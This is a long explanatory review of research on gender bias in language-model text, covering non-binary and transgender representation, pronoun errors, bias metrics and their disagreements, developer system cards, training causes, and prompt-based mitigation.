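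The models' answers were polite partly because of how the test was designed. Human participants chose the best word for each group from a list that included negative options such as "cold", and they chose the most negative words for non-binary people. The researchers removed those options for the models, which generally refused to use them. They also turned off safety settings because models often refused the prompts, with Gemini refusing about a third. Ordinary users may therefore see fewer stereotypes than the study found, but also more refusals to write about these groups.

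*Unequal Voices* (2025) also found, using three separate methods, that models generate identifiably different text in queer and non-queer contexts. This supports the general finding that the text differs, but different text isn't necessarily more negative.

None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026. The newest models in *QueerGen*, such as Gemma 3, date from early 2025, so it isn't clear whether current models still write about non-binary people mainly in terms of hardship. A fairly easy test would be to ask a current model for stories about a non-binary baker and a cisgender baker, then have readers judge how much of each story is about the character's gender or struggles.

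### Whose view of non-binary people?

A favourable description of a group can still differ from how its members describe themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and four models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They asked the models to answer questions as a non-binary person, for example about life in American society or views on immigration. They then compared the models' answers with those of non-binary people and those of other people imitating them.

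The researchers used six measures of similarity. For one, they represented each answer as a vector and checked whether the closest human answer came from a non-binary person or an imitator. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America. In 16 of them, the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations. The same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for two questions on which identity might influence someone's opinion. The researchers found no such pattern when the task was to label text, for instance as toxic or not.

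The six measures use the same answers, so the 16 of 24 comparisons are not 16 independent findings. The result is also not unique to marginalised groups. When models answered as a White person, 23 of the 24 comparisons for the question about American life favoured the imitations.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because non-binary people seldom state their gender when they write, while other people often use the label "non-binary" to discuss them. A model that learns what follows "non-binary person" may therefore learn mostly from text by other people. For some groups, the researchers could reduce the problem by replacing the label with a typical name, but no name reliably indicates that a person is non-binary.

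### Wrong pronouns

Misgendering means referring to someone with words for the wrong gender. It is easier to measure than hostility because a researcher can compare pronouns without judging tone. In TANGO's other test, Ovalle and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Casey is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film", then checked which pronouns the models used next. The 2,880 prompts used "she", "he", "they" and the neopronouns "xe", "ey" and "fae", which are newer alternatives to the traditional pronouns.

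| Model | Correct after "he" or "she" | Correct after "they" | Correct after a neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 96% | 95% | 74% |

Human annotators judged the texts from the first three models. OPT scored 61% partly because it often just repeated the prompt, including the pronoun. The researchers also built an automatic check that compares the prompt's pronoun with the first pronoun in the new text. The check can be wrong when that first pronoun refers to someone else, such as Casey's brother, but it agreed with the annotators on 85% to 95% of texts, depending on the model.

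After "xe", the three older models mostly made the mistake of switching to "he". They also seemed not to treat some neopronouns as pronouns. "Fae" followed "the" or "a", as a noun would, in 43% of the cases where it was the subject. Singular "they" caused fewer errors after a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra" than after a name. English speakers have long used "they" for people they don't know, so the training text probably has more examples of that use.

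ChatGPT, tested soon after its release, made few errors with "he" and "she" and only slightly more with "they", but it got about one neopronoun in four wrong. Error rates may be higher in longer stories. TANGO's prompts are one sentence long and give the pronoun directly, while a story with several characters gives a model more chances to use the wrong pronoun.

### Characters who never appear

All of these tests tell the model about the character's identity or pronouns. The study by Shieh and colleagues did neither, so it can show whether models invent non-binary characters by themselves. The researchers calculated a representation ratio:

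R = share of characters in the stories / share of people in the population

A ratio of 1 means that a group is as common in the stories as in the census. In stories from prompts where neither character had power over the other, the median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10. In four of the five models, characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total. ChatGPT 3.5 was the exception, reaching 3.9% in stories about school. Couples in which both partners were non-binary had a ratio of 0.04.

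The true shares may be even lower, because the count includes characters called "they", some of whom may simply have no stated gender.

Mickel and colleagues found almost no non-binary people in their biographies and personas either. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, the share was 0% in all 63 occupations. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 0% in 35 occupations and above 1.6%, the researchers' estimate for the US population, in only 12. Chance can't explain the zeros, because a model that matched the 1.6% estimate would have produced about 200 non-binary people in 12,600 texts (200 per occupation). However, the count leaves out anyone the text referred to only as "they".

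Transgender characters are harder to count. A transgender woman in a story is usually "she", so a pronoun count can't distinguish her from a cisgender woman. Researchers can identify her as transgender only if the text says so, and there is usually no reason to mention it. They therefore can't assume that every "she" is a cisgender woman, or calculate how many transgender characters are missing.

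Researchers can count explicit mentions of transgender and non-binary people, but these are very rare. In Shieh and colleagues' 150,000 stories about work, only 12 characters were identified by the words "gay" or "transgender". Ten had a subordinate role and none had a dominant one. The researchers report that openly gay or transgender characters mostly appeared in stories about losing their homes after coming out, often with a kind social worker as the heroine. This pattern is plausible and resembles the focus on hardship in Ostrow and Lopez's study, but it comes from very few stories and combines gay and transgender characters.

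The few non-binary characters also tended to depend on others. In Llama 2's stories about couples and money, a non-binary character called Alex appeared 32 times and relied on a partner for support every time. By comparison, the man had the money in 66% of the stories about straight couples. One name in one model is weak evidence about non-binary characters in general, but a result of 32 out of 32 is unlikely to be due to chance.

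### When a model invents many non-binary people

A different prompt format can reverse the shortage of non-binary people. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to a personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the person who had answered it. The prompt didn't state a gender, but gender was one of eight fields the model had to fill in. The researchers used 826 sets of answers, then changed them to give the highest possible score for either neuroticism or psychoticism. The table shows the percentage of non-binary personas.

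| Model | Original answers | Maximum neuroticism | Maximum psychoticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 40% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the original answers, GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, far above any population estimate. Language models therefore do not always leave out non-binary people. The models in the other two studies left them out of stories and biographies, but a form with a gender field may lead a model to use more options. GPT-3.5 and the Llama models left out non-binary people even with that field.

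The jump in psychoticism scores is more troubling. Amidei and colleagues warn that models may be linking LGBTQ+ identities with mental disorder. But the questionnaire's psychoticism scale largely measures nonconformity and disregard for social rules and, despite its name, doesn't diagnose psychosis. The models may therefore have associated being non-binary with being unconventional.

Other changes in the personas fit that explanation. With maximum psychoticism, 98% of GPT-4o's personas had progressive politics, up from 35%, and creative jobs became more common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 82% of its personas a race outside the four main categories, up from 3%. Le Jeune and colleagues likewise found that all 23 of their models linked non-binary characters with the arts. Changing one answer at a time would show whether the shift comes from the questions about rules and convention or the ones about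 hostility. In either case, non-binary characters who follow the rules and have conventional jobs would be rare.

### How strong the evidence is for each identity

The evidence differs so much between identities that a single statement about "transgender and non-binary people" would be misleading.

| Identity | When the prompt states it | When the prompt leaves gender open |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | Moderate evidence of a focus on hardship and an outsider's view, in models from 2024 and earlier. No higher toxicity than for women in TANGO. | Strong evidence of absence from stories and biographies by several models up to 2024. GPT-4o's personas are a clear exception. |
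| Transgender people | Weak evidence of more negative text than for women. Good evidence of more toxic text than for men, but only in small, old models. | Explicit mentions are very rare, but nobody can say how many characters are missing. |
| Genderfluid, genderqueer and gender-nonconforming people | The highest toxicity rates in TANGO, from three small models and without a human check for these identities. | No separate counts. |
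| People who use neopronouns | Strong evidence of misgendering in models up to 2023. | No separate counts. |

The largest gap in the research is on differences between transgender women and transgender men. Stereotypes about the two groups may differ as much as those about women and men in general, but TANGO gives a single toxicity rate for "transgender", and *QueerGen*'s main averages combine both groups with 18 other identities. A useful test would compare stories about a transgender woman, a cisgender woman, a transgender man and a cisgender man, and include transgender readers among the raters.

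## Comparing results across models, measures and years

In 2020, GPT-3 was more likely to produce male words than female words after most job titles. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found mostly women in newer models' stories about workers. Language model text may have shifted from favouring men to favouring women, but these two results can't establish that. One comes from the probabilities of single words and the other from characters' names, and no model was tested both ways.

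A comparison is safest when both models answered the same prompts under the same settings and researchers scored the texts the same way. Looser comparisons are reasonable only if different tests tend to rank models in the same order. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) checked whether tests of gender and occupation do so.

### Three scores for the same texts

Lum and colleagues adapted three scores from earlier research. For each occupation, p_m is the share of texts about men and p_f the share about women. The share whose character has the majority gender of real workers in that job is p_s, and the share with the other gender is p_a. With O occupations, the scores are

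neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) Σ (p_s − p_a)

The name "neutrality" is confusing because a score of 0 means perfect balance and 1 means no balance. A model might write 10% of its nurses and 70% of its mechanics as men.

| | p_m − p_f | Absolute value | p_s − p_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Mechanic | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
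| Average | −0.2 (skew) | 0.6 (neutrality) | 0.6 (stereotype) |

Neutrality and stereotype are equal here because both jobs lean in the stereotyped direction. If only 30% of the mechanics were men, neutrality would still be 0.6, but stereotype would fall to 0.2 and skew would fall to −0.6.

The next table shows some extreme models on a list with equal numbers of female-majority and male-majority jobs.

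| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half women and half men in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only women | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only men | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only women in female-majority jobs, only men in the rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that writes only women gets the same stereotype score as a perfectly balanced one. In newer models, a surplus of women can therefore lower the stereotype score even if the model writes nurses as women just as often as before. In Chen and colleagues' stories, where women were typically 65% to 80% of the characters, the skew (men's share minus women's share) would be about −0.3 to −0.6.

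Lum and colleagues chose the least biased model by treating the most negative skew or stereotype score as the best. Under that rule, a model that wrote only about women would get the best possible skew score. Ranking models by how far their scores are from zero would favor balanced models instead.

Neutrality also depends on the number of texts. It can't be negative, so chance differences between the numbers of women and men raise it. A model equally likely to choose either gender would score about 0.14 on average with 30 texts per occupation and 0.10 with 64. Lum and colleagues collected 30 from some models and 64 from others, which gives the second group a small advantage if the models are close to balance.

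### Does a short test predict longer text?

The short test comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The researchers gave each model an occupation and the word "is", as in "accountant is". They calculated the total probability that the next word would be one of 11 male words, such as "he" or "boy", and the total probability that it would be one of 11 female words. Half of the 40 occupations have a female majority and half have a male majority.

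The models also wrote three kinds of longer text about the same occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job
- a persona, or short profile, of a worker who uses a product built on a language model
- a short paragraph for someone learning English.

None of these prompts stated a gender, but the persona prompt asked the model to include one, and the language-learning prompt asked for many pronouns. The researchers labelled each text by its gendered pronouns and dropped texts that had none.

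The researchers tested nine models: three sizes of Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. They could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 or Mixtral, so they could run the short test on only the other seven. The table gives the rank correlations between those seven models' scores on the short test and on each kind of longer text.

| | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
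| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language-learning paragraphs | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. For each of the three scores, Lum and colleagues also checked whether the best model on the short test was the best on each kind of longer text. It was not the best in any of the nine comparisons. This is only weak evidence against the short test, because picking models at random would also miss the best one all nine times about a quarter of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

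Seven models are too few to show that the short test is useless. With seven, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and even the highest value in the table, 0.57, is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.9. The models also come from only two families, so they are not seven independent cases. The study needed more models. More texts would not help much, since each model wrote at least 1,200 of each kind, enough to measure its skew to within about 0.06.

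Models' scores on one of the three kinds of longer text didn't predict their scores on the others either, even with all nine models included. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and language-learning paragraphs, and 0.18 between personas and language-learning paragraphs. Larger positive and negative correlations may have cancelled out in these averages. Still, the study gives no good reason to assume that a model that writes balanced bedtime stories will also write balanced personas.

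The short test may be better at ranking jobs than at ranking models. Lum and colleagues repeated part of the study on the three Llama 2 models with ten wordings of each prompt. When they averaged the results over the ten wordings, the gender skew of the 40 occupations in the short test correlated at 0.33 to 0.66 with their skew in longer text, for every model and every kind of text. Construction workers and carpenters skewed strongly male in both, and housekeepers and receptionists strongly female. Jobs such as carpenter may have such a similar skew in most models that the jobs are easy to rank, while the differences between models are small.

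Lum and colleagues describe the results for occupations as mostly close to zero because they include comparisons of one wording with the average of ten. Those correlations are often negative, and much lower than the correlations between two single wordings or between two averages of ten. This pattern is odd and could come from a mix-up in the order of the occupations, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

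All nine models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models often give most jobs a single gender. This could make different tests agree more if each job gets the same gender in every kind of text, or less if the gender depends on the kind of text. A repeat of the study with twenty or thirty current models would be far more informative than the original.

### Do other measures agree?

Lum and colleagues kept the scores the same and changed the text. Other researchers have compared different ways to score harm. Hosseini and colleagues studied 24 older models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, and proposed a "safety score". It compares harmful sentences about a group with harmless ones, and is roughly the share of such pairs in which the model finds the harmful sentence less likely. They then calculated how their score for women correlated with three other measures:

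- regard, as the share of text that the classifier labels positive or neutral
- StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to others
- a pronoun test, which measures how strongly an occupation pushes the model towards the stereotyped pronoun.

Higher scores are better on the safety score and regard, but worse on StereoSet and the pronoun test. A measure from the first pair therefore agrees with one from the second when their correlation is negative.

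| Measures compared | Type of model | Correlation | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun test on two sets of sentences | Text-generating | 0.95 | Strongly |
| Regard and the pronoun test | Text-generating | −0.76 and −0.75 | Yes |
| Safety score and regard | Text-generating | 0.11 | Hardly |
| Safety score and the pronoun test | Text-generating | 0.20 and 0.15 | No, slightly opposed |
| Safety score and StereoSet | Gap-filling, such as BERT | −0.91 | Strongly |

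Hosseini and colleagues seem to have misread the signs of some correlations. They call the negative correlations in gap-filling models "disparities", but a value of −0.91 means that models with better safety scores were also less stereotyped on StereoSet. They count the weak positive correlations with the pronoun test in text-generating models as support for their score, but these mean that models with better safety scores had a slight tendency to be more stereotyped on that test.

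The same pronoun test ranked the models almost the same way on two sets of sentences, so the disagreements elsewhere probably come from what each measure captures. Regard's agreement with the pronoun test is encouraging for people who use regard, but at most seven of the models generate text, and most of those are GPT-2 in different sizes. Any two measures that change steadily with model size would correlate in such a group, even if they had nothing else in common.

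Different measures can also give conflicting results for a single model. In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, researchers gave GPT-3 openings about women and men and divided the average score for women by the average for men. One set of openings, BOLD, comes from Wikipedia articles, and the other consists of simple templates such as "The woman is the most". The table gives the ratios when GPT-3 generated ten tokens at a temperature of 1.

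| Measure and program | BOLD | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Detoxify | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Toxicity, Perspective | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, VADER | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Regard | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Two programs that are supposed to measure toxicity disagreed on the BOLD openings. One rated the text about women 83% more toxic than the text about men, and the other rated it 15% less toxic. The two sentiment programs also reversed order between the two sets of openings, while the regard measure showed almost no difference on either set.

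Ratios can exaggerate such disagreements. If almost none of the text is toxic, averages of 0.002 and 0.001 give a ratio of 2, although no reader would notice the difference. The table in the paper also has no margins of error, and GPT-3 wrote only five continuations per opening. Reporting both averages with margins of error, as well as the ratio, would be more informative.

Text length also changed which set of prompts showed more bias. With GPT-2, the toxicity ratio for BOLD rose from 1.07 at ten new tokens to 1.43 at fifty, while the ratio for the templates went from 1.27 to 1.23. The programs scored the opening and the continuation together, so the researchers' own words made up more of the scored text when the continuation was short. This may explain part of the rise for BOLD.

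Prompt wording can also change which of two newer models looks less biased. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored from 0.08 to 0.12 on gender identity across 22 combinations of prompts on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. These scores are for questions whose text contains the answer, and 0 is the fairest result. Another model that scored 0.10 would look more biased than GPT-5.5 under some of these prompts and less biased under others.

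### What developers publish

OpenAI's main published test of gender bias concerns the gender of the user rather than that of characters in the text. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot responds differently to people with female and male names. They took the first messages of real chats and had six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answer each message for users with different names. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor.

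Answers vary by chance, so John will sometimes get the nursing advice. The researchers therefore subtracted the reversed cases:

H = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

If 5% of pairs of answers fit a stereotype and 4% fit it in reverse, H is 1%. At first, GPT-4o labelled nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often still did after the researchers swapped the names. They solved this by hiding which answer belonged to which user and having GPT-4o work out the match as part of its judgment.

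For random chats, H was below 0.1% in every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as "write a story", where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. On 50 pairs of answers, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average ratings of human judges.

The score doesn't measure how a model portrays characters by default. If a model made every nurse a woman and every mechanic a man, whatever the user's name, Mary and John would get the same kinds of stories and H would be zero. A later version of a model could be more stereotyped and still have a lower H. The test also compares only female and male names, so it provides no evidence about non-binary users.

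Later versions of this test appear in OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.5 card includes one, and the GPT-5.6 card (2026) describes the method. The user says, for example, "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian" and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o again compares the answers. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o-mini had often given biased answers to them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as difficult as ordinary use and divides the result by ten.

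Dividing every score by ten doesn't change the order of the models, but the results are only rough estimates of bias in ordinary use. Choosing prompts on which one model did badly creates a larger problem. If the prompts were chosen because GPT-4o-mini did badly on them, a newer model that is equally biased overall, but on different prompts, will score better because the set contains few of its own failures. Comparisons between two later models, such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, are less affected.

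Lum and colleagues note that Google tested Flan-PaLM with BBQ in 2022 and Anthropic tested Claude with it in 2023, and that both described a lower score as an improvement. BBQ questions have fixed answers, so a lower score is weak evidence of who appears in the stories a model writes or how it describes them.

Scores in different system cards are also hard to compare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its new safety results because policies, graders and datasets change. The card also notes that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. These cautions concern safety tests in general, but the same reasons apply to tests of gender bias.

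Public tests would make comparisons between companies easier, but practitioners who measure these harms often distrust them. For *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), researchers interviewed 12 practitioners, half of them at large technology companies. Eleven doubted that public tests measure what they are supposed to, and eleven said the tests did not fit their own products well enough. Six were uncomfortable with public tests because a model might have been trained on them. Some used a public test only as inspiration for a private one, which avoids that problem but leaves outsiders unable to compare results.

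### A checklist for comparing two models

These questions apply to any claim that one model is less gender-biased than another.

1. Did both models get the same prompts? A model tested on bears and a model tested on lawyers can't be ranked. The list of jobs should be the same too, and the prompts should not come from one model's known failures.
2. Were the settings the same? These include the temperature, the length of the text and the system prompt (the developer's or researcher's standing instructions to the model). The exact version and date matter as well. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, record the model version, the evaluation date and the system prompt in a "Fairness Card". Their example for one Qwen2.5 model explicitly excludes claims about other Qwen versions.
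3. Did the researchers label and score the texts in the same way, and did the method work equally well on both models? Mickel and colleagues' word counts, for example, failed far more often on GPT-3.5's texts than on Llama 3.1's.
4. Is the baseline the same? If one model makes 45% of its lawyers women and another 55%, they are equally far from half. If women are 40% of real lawyers, the first model is much closer to the workforce.
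5. What happened to texts with no gender? In the animal stories from *Neutrality Bites*, Mistral's skew is 0.28 when the neutral stories count as zero, and GPT-5.1's is 0.63. Without the neutral stories, Mistral's is 0.99 and GPT-5.1's is 0.95. Mistral looks far less skewed by the first method and slightly more skewed by the second, so a fair report gives both.
6. Is there an interval for the difference between the models? Suppose one model writes 60% women and another 68%, each with a margin of 5 points. The two intervals overlap, but the margin for the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the gap of 8 is still statistically significant.
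7. How many comparisons did the researchers make? If two models are identical and a study compares them on 20 independent scores, the chance of at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level is 64%. The simplest correction divides 5% by 20 and accepts only results with p below 0.0025. A report that mentions one significant score should also list the other 19.

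## Causes of the stereotypes and attempts to reduce them

Even a careful comparison of two models doesn't show why they differ. To find the cause, researchers have to change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. Few can do this, because most developers don't publish their training text or the intermediate versions of their models. The best evidence therefore comes from a few open model families, such as OLMo and Pythia.

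### Associations in the training text

If "she" often follows "the nurse" in a model's training text, the model will learn to give "she" a high probability there, much as in Jurafsky and Martin's example of professors and "he". This can happen even if the text contains no prejudiced statements, since many true sentences about female nurses have the same effect.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed this process through more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in one descriptive word, so that one fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it, and recorded which sentence each checkpoint gave the higher probability. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, the long first stage of training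 on general text, and then stayed roughly level.

To see whether these preferences follow the training text, the researchers measured how often two words a and b occur together, compared with what chance would produce:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose "girl" appears in 1% of passages and "gentle" in 2%. If the words were unrelated, 0.02% of passages would contain both. If 0.06% do, their PMI is log 3, or 1.1. If "fierce" also appears in 2% of passages, but only 0.01% contain both "fierce" and "girl", their PMI is log 0.5, or −0.7. The PMI with "girl" is then 1.8 higher for "gentle" than for "fierce".

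The models tended to have stronger stereotyped preferences on sentence pairs where this difference was larger. In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the correlation was absent at the start of training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from ordinary word patterns, although choosing between two sentences is very different from writing a story.

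Changing the training text is a more direct test. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text and found that leaving Reddit out of one mixture moved the gender scores closer to neutral. But each mixture had only one model, so the Reddit result could be partly chance. In a separate comparison, ten Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 3.9 percentage points in overall bias and by 19.4 points on stereotypes about physical appearance. The Reddit comparison needs repeating with several models per mixture.

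### Copying or amplifying

A model copies its training text if women make up the same share of engineers in its output as in that text. If the share in the output is further from an even split, the model amplifies the imbalance. Lucy and Bamman found a correlation between GPT-3's stories and published novels, but this doesn't show whether the model copies or amplifies, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences.

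*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) directly compares women's share in the training text and the output of OLMo 7B, which was trained on a public collection called Dolma. For each of 220 jobs, the researchers sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma and counted female and male words in sentences that mention the job. Female words were more common for only 28 jobs. They then had the model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Women's share in these texts was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma, and the researchers conclude that the model amplifies the imbalance.

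The counting rules may account for some of that gap. The researchers counted gendered words in Dolma sentence by sentence, but they labelled each generated text as a whole and discarded any that contained both female and male words. Suppose 30% of the gendered words near a job are female, and each generated text contains two such words, drawn independently. Then 9% of texts have two female words and 49% have two male ones. After the mixed texts are discarded, women's share is 9 / 58, or 16%, although the model copied the word frequencies exactly. In real texts most of the gendered words refer to the same person, so the distortion would be smaller, but the gap it would need to explain is only 8.5 points. Labelling passages from Dolma by the same rule as the generated texts would show how much of the gap comes from the counting rules.

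A low sampling temperature can also exaggerate an imbalance, but that probably wasn't important here, since the results barely changed across four sampling settings.

### Does alignment training add women?

If the training text leans male, it can't explain why so many newer models write mostly about women. Chen and colleagues suspected that alignment training was the cause. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model without alignment training. The two newer models wrote mostly female protagonists, while 82% of GPT-2 XL's protagonists were male.

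The contrast is large, but alignment training is only one of many differences between these models. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, is much smaller than GPT-4o and was trained on different text. It is also a base model, so it would treat "Please provide a story opening" as text to continue. Any of these differences could have changed the share of women. Comparing a base model with its own later versions would be a better test of the effect of alignment training.

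Thaler and colleagues did this with two later versions of OLMo 7B. Developers made the first by training the model on example answers (fine-tuning), and the second by training the first further on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The table shows how many percentage points women's share in each model's texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

| Jobs | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
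|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| All 220 jobs | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The first increase cannot be attributed to training alone, because the prompts also changed. The base model got unfinished sentences, while the later versions got requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". The second increase is the strongest evidence that alignment training can raise women's share, which rose by almost 17 points between two tuned versions given the same prompts.

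In the preference data, male words outnumbered female ones in both sets of answers, but the average imbalance was smaller in the preferred answers (12.8%) than in the rejected ones (20.4%). Training a model towards the preferred answers may therefore have favoured women without any developer intending it. Retraining the model on pairs with equal imbalances would test this.

Gadhia and colleagues also found more female characters after alignment training in OLMo 3. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training, and 3.14 times after a final stage of training on tasks with checkable answers. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share of women from 40% to 68% in one job, but only from 5% to 14% in a job that started with few women.

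Most of the increase came at the first step, where the prompt also changed. The later increases are small compared with their uncertainty, since the 95% interval is 1.72 to 3.11 after the first stage and 2.14 to 4.62 after the last. The OLMo 3 results therefore add less support than the steady rise in the odds suggests.

In OLMo 3's base model, women already made up a larger share of workers than in US labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues checked, so alignment training can't have directly caused that surplus. The prompt may have contributed, because it included an instruction to fill in missing details "(for example: name, gender, ethnicity)", and mentioning gender can change the result. Newer pretraining text may also contain stories written by earlier chatbots, and a base model trained on those stories would learn the same patterns.

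Simple word counts in the fine-tuning data don't explain the increase either. In OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 jobs in the main test were associated with men.

The stereotypes changed much less than the number of female characters. Among characters in the 15 jobs, mechanics and carpenters were still the least likely to be female. On Yahia and colleagues' sentence pairs, the preference for stereotypes changed only slightly after alignment training, and whether it rose or fell depended on the model and the type of stereotype.

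Gadhia and colleagues also scored the tone of the narratives in which OLMo 3 had chosen the gender. In the base model, sentiment and regard did not differ significantly between women and men. After alignment training, the model wrote about women more often, but sentiment fell for both genders. It fell further for women after two of the three stages, by 0.28 and 0.41 standard deviations, though women's narratives had started out slightly more positive.

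### Gender inside the model

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a classifier to detect gender from these numbers. This shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the information affects the text. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

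Yahia and colleagues did so for the sentence pairs in three steps:

1. They ran the model normally and measured how strongly it preferred the stereotyped sentence.
2. They added random noise to the numbers for the group word, such as "girl", and measured the preference again.
3. They kept the noise but restored the original activations at one token and one layer.

The share of the preference that comes back is

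(restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If the preference is 0.5 normally, 0.1 with noise and 0.4 after the repair, the share restored is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The researchers then repaired tuned models with activations from their base versions, and base models with activations from their tuned versions. These restored about as much of the preference as the model's own activations did. This held in small models from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, which suggests that alignment training left the internal basis of these stereotypes mostly intact.

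Muthukumarana and colleagues tried a similar intervention on whole stories, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models in their study of bedtime stories for daughters and sons. A classifier correctly identified the listener as a daughter or a son from the model's activations at least 99.75% of the time, which is unsurprising because the prompt included this information.

They then replaced the activations at the last token of a "son" prompt with those from the matching "daughter" prompt, and did the reverse. They tried this at three of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, with 96 combinations of country and narrator. Because any disturbance might change a story, they compared each swap with a random change of the same size. None of the 12 comparisons of agency and communion words showed a significant difference.

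A result like this can mean that the swap did nothing or that the experiment was too small to detect its effect. Without any intervention, the model's stories for sons had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than its stories for daughters. A swap that fully turned one kind of story into the other would have changed the counts by about those amounts. All 12 confidence intervals exclude a change that large in the expected direction, but they are consistent with the swap having transferred up to about half of the agency gap and a fifth of the communion gap.

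The swap did not carry over most of the difference, but the listener's gender could still affect the stories through other activations. The swap changed the activations at one later token, but the word "son" remained in the prompt, and the model can use every earlier token while it writes. A stronger experiment would change the activations at the word "son" itself, in all layers, and check whether the stories then resemble those for daughters.

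### Asking the model for balance

The cheapest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, compared a plain instruction with a more elaborate method that uses the model's own account of its choices. They asked three models for batches of 24 stories about professionals in each of 25 occupational groups, with three kinds of prompt:

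- The starting prompt asked for stories in which the characters "have an ethnicity and gender".
- The plain instruction asked for "an equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders".
- For the explanation method, the researchers showed the model the distribution in its first batch and asked why it had turned out that way. They then requested a new batch with equal proportions and told the model to take its explanation into account.

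In one explanation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed the gender and ethnicity of the managers it described to who usually holds such roles in Western media and literature. The table shows the percentage of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Starting prompt | Plain instruction | Explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
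| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

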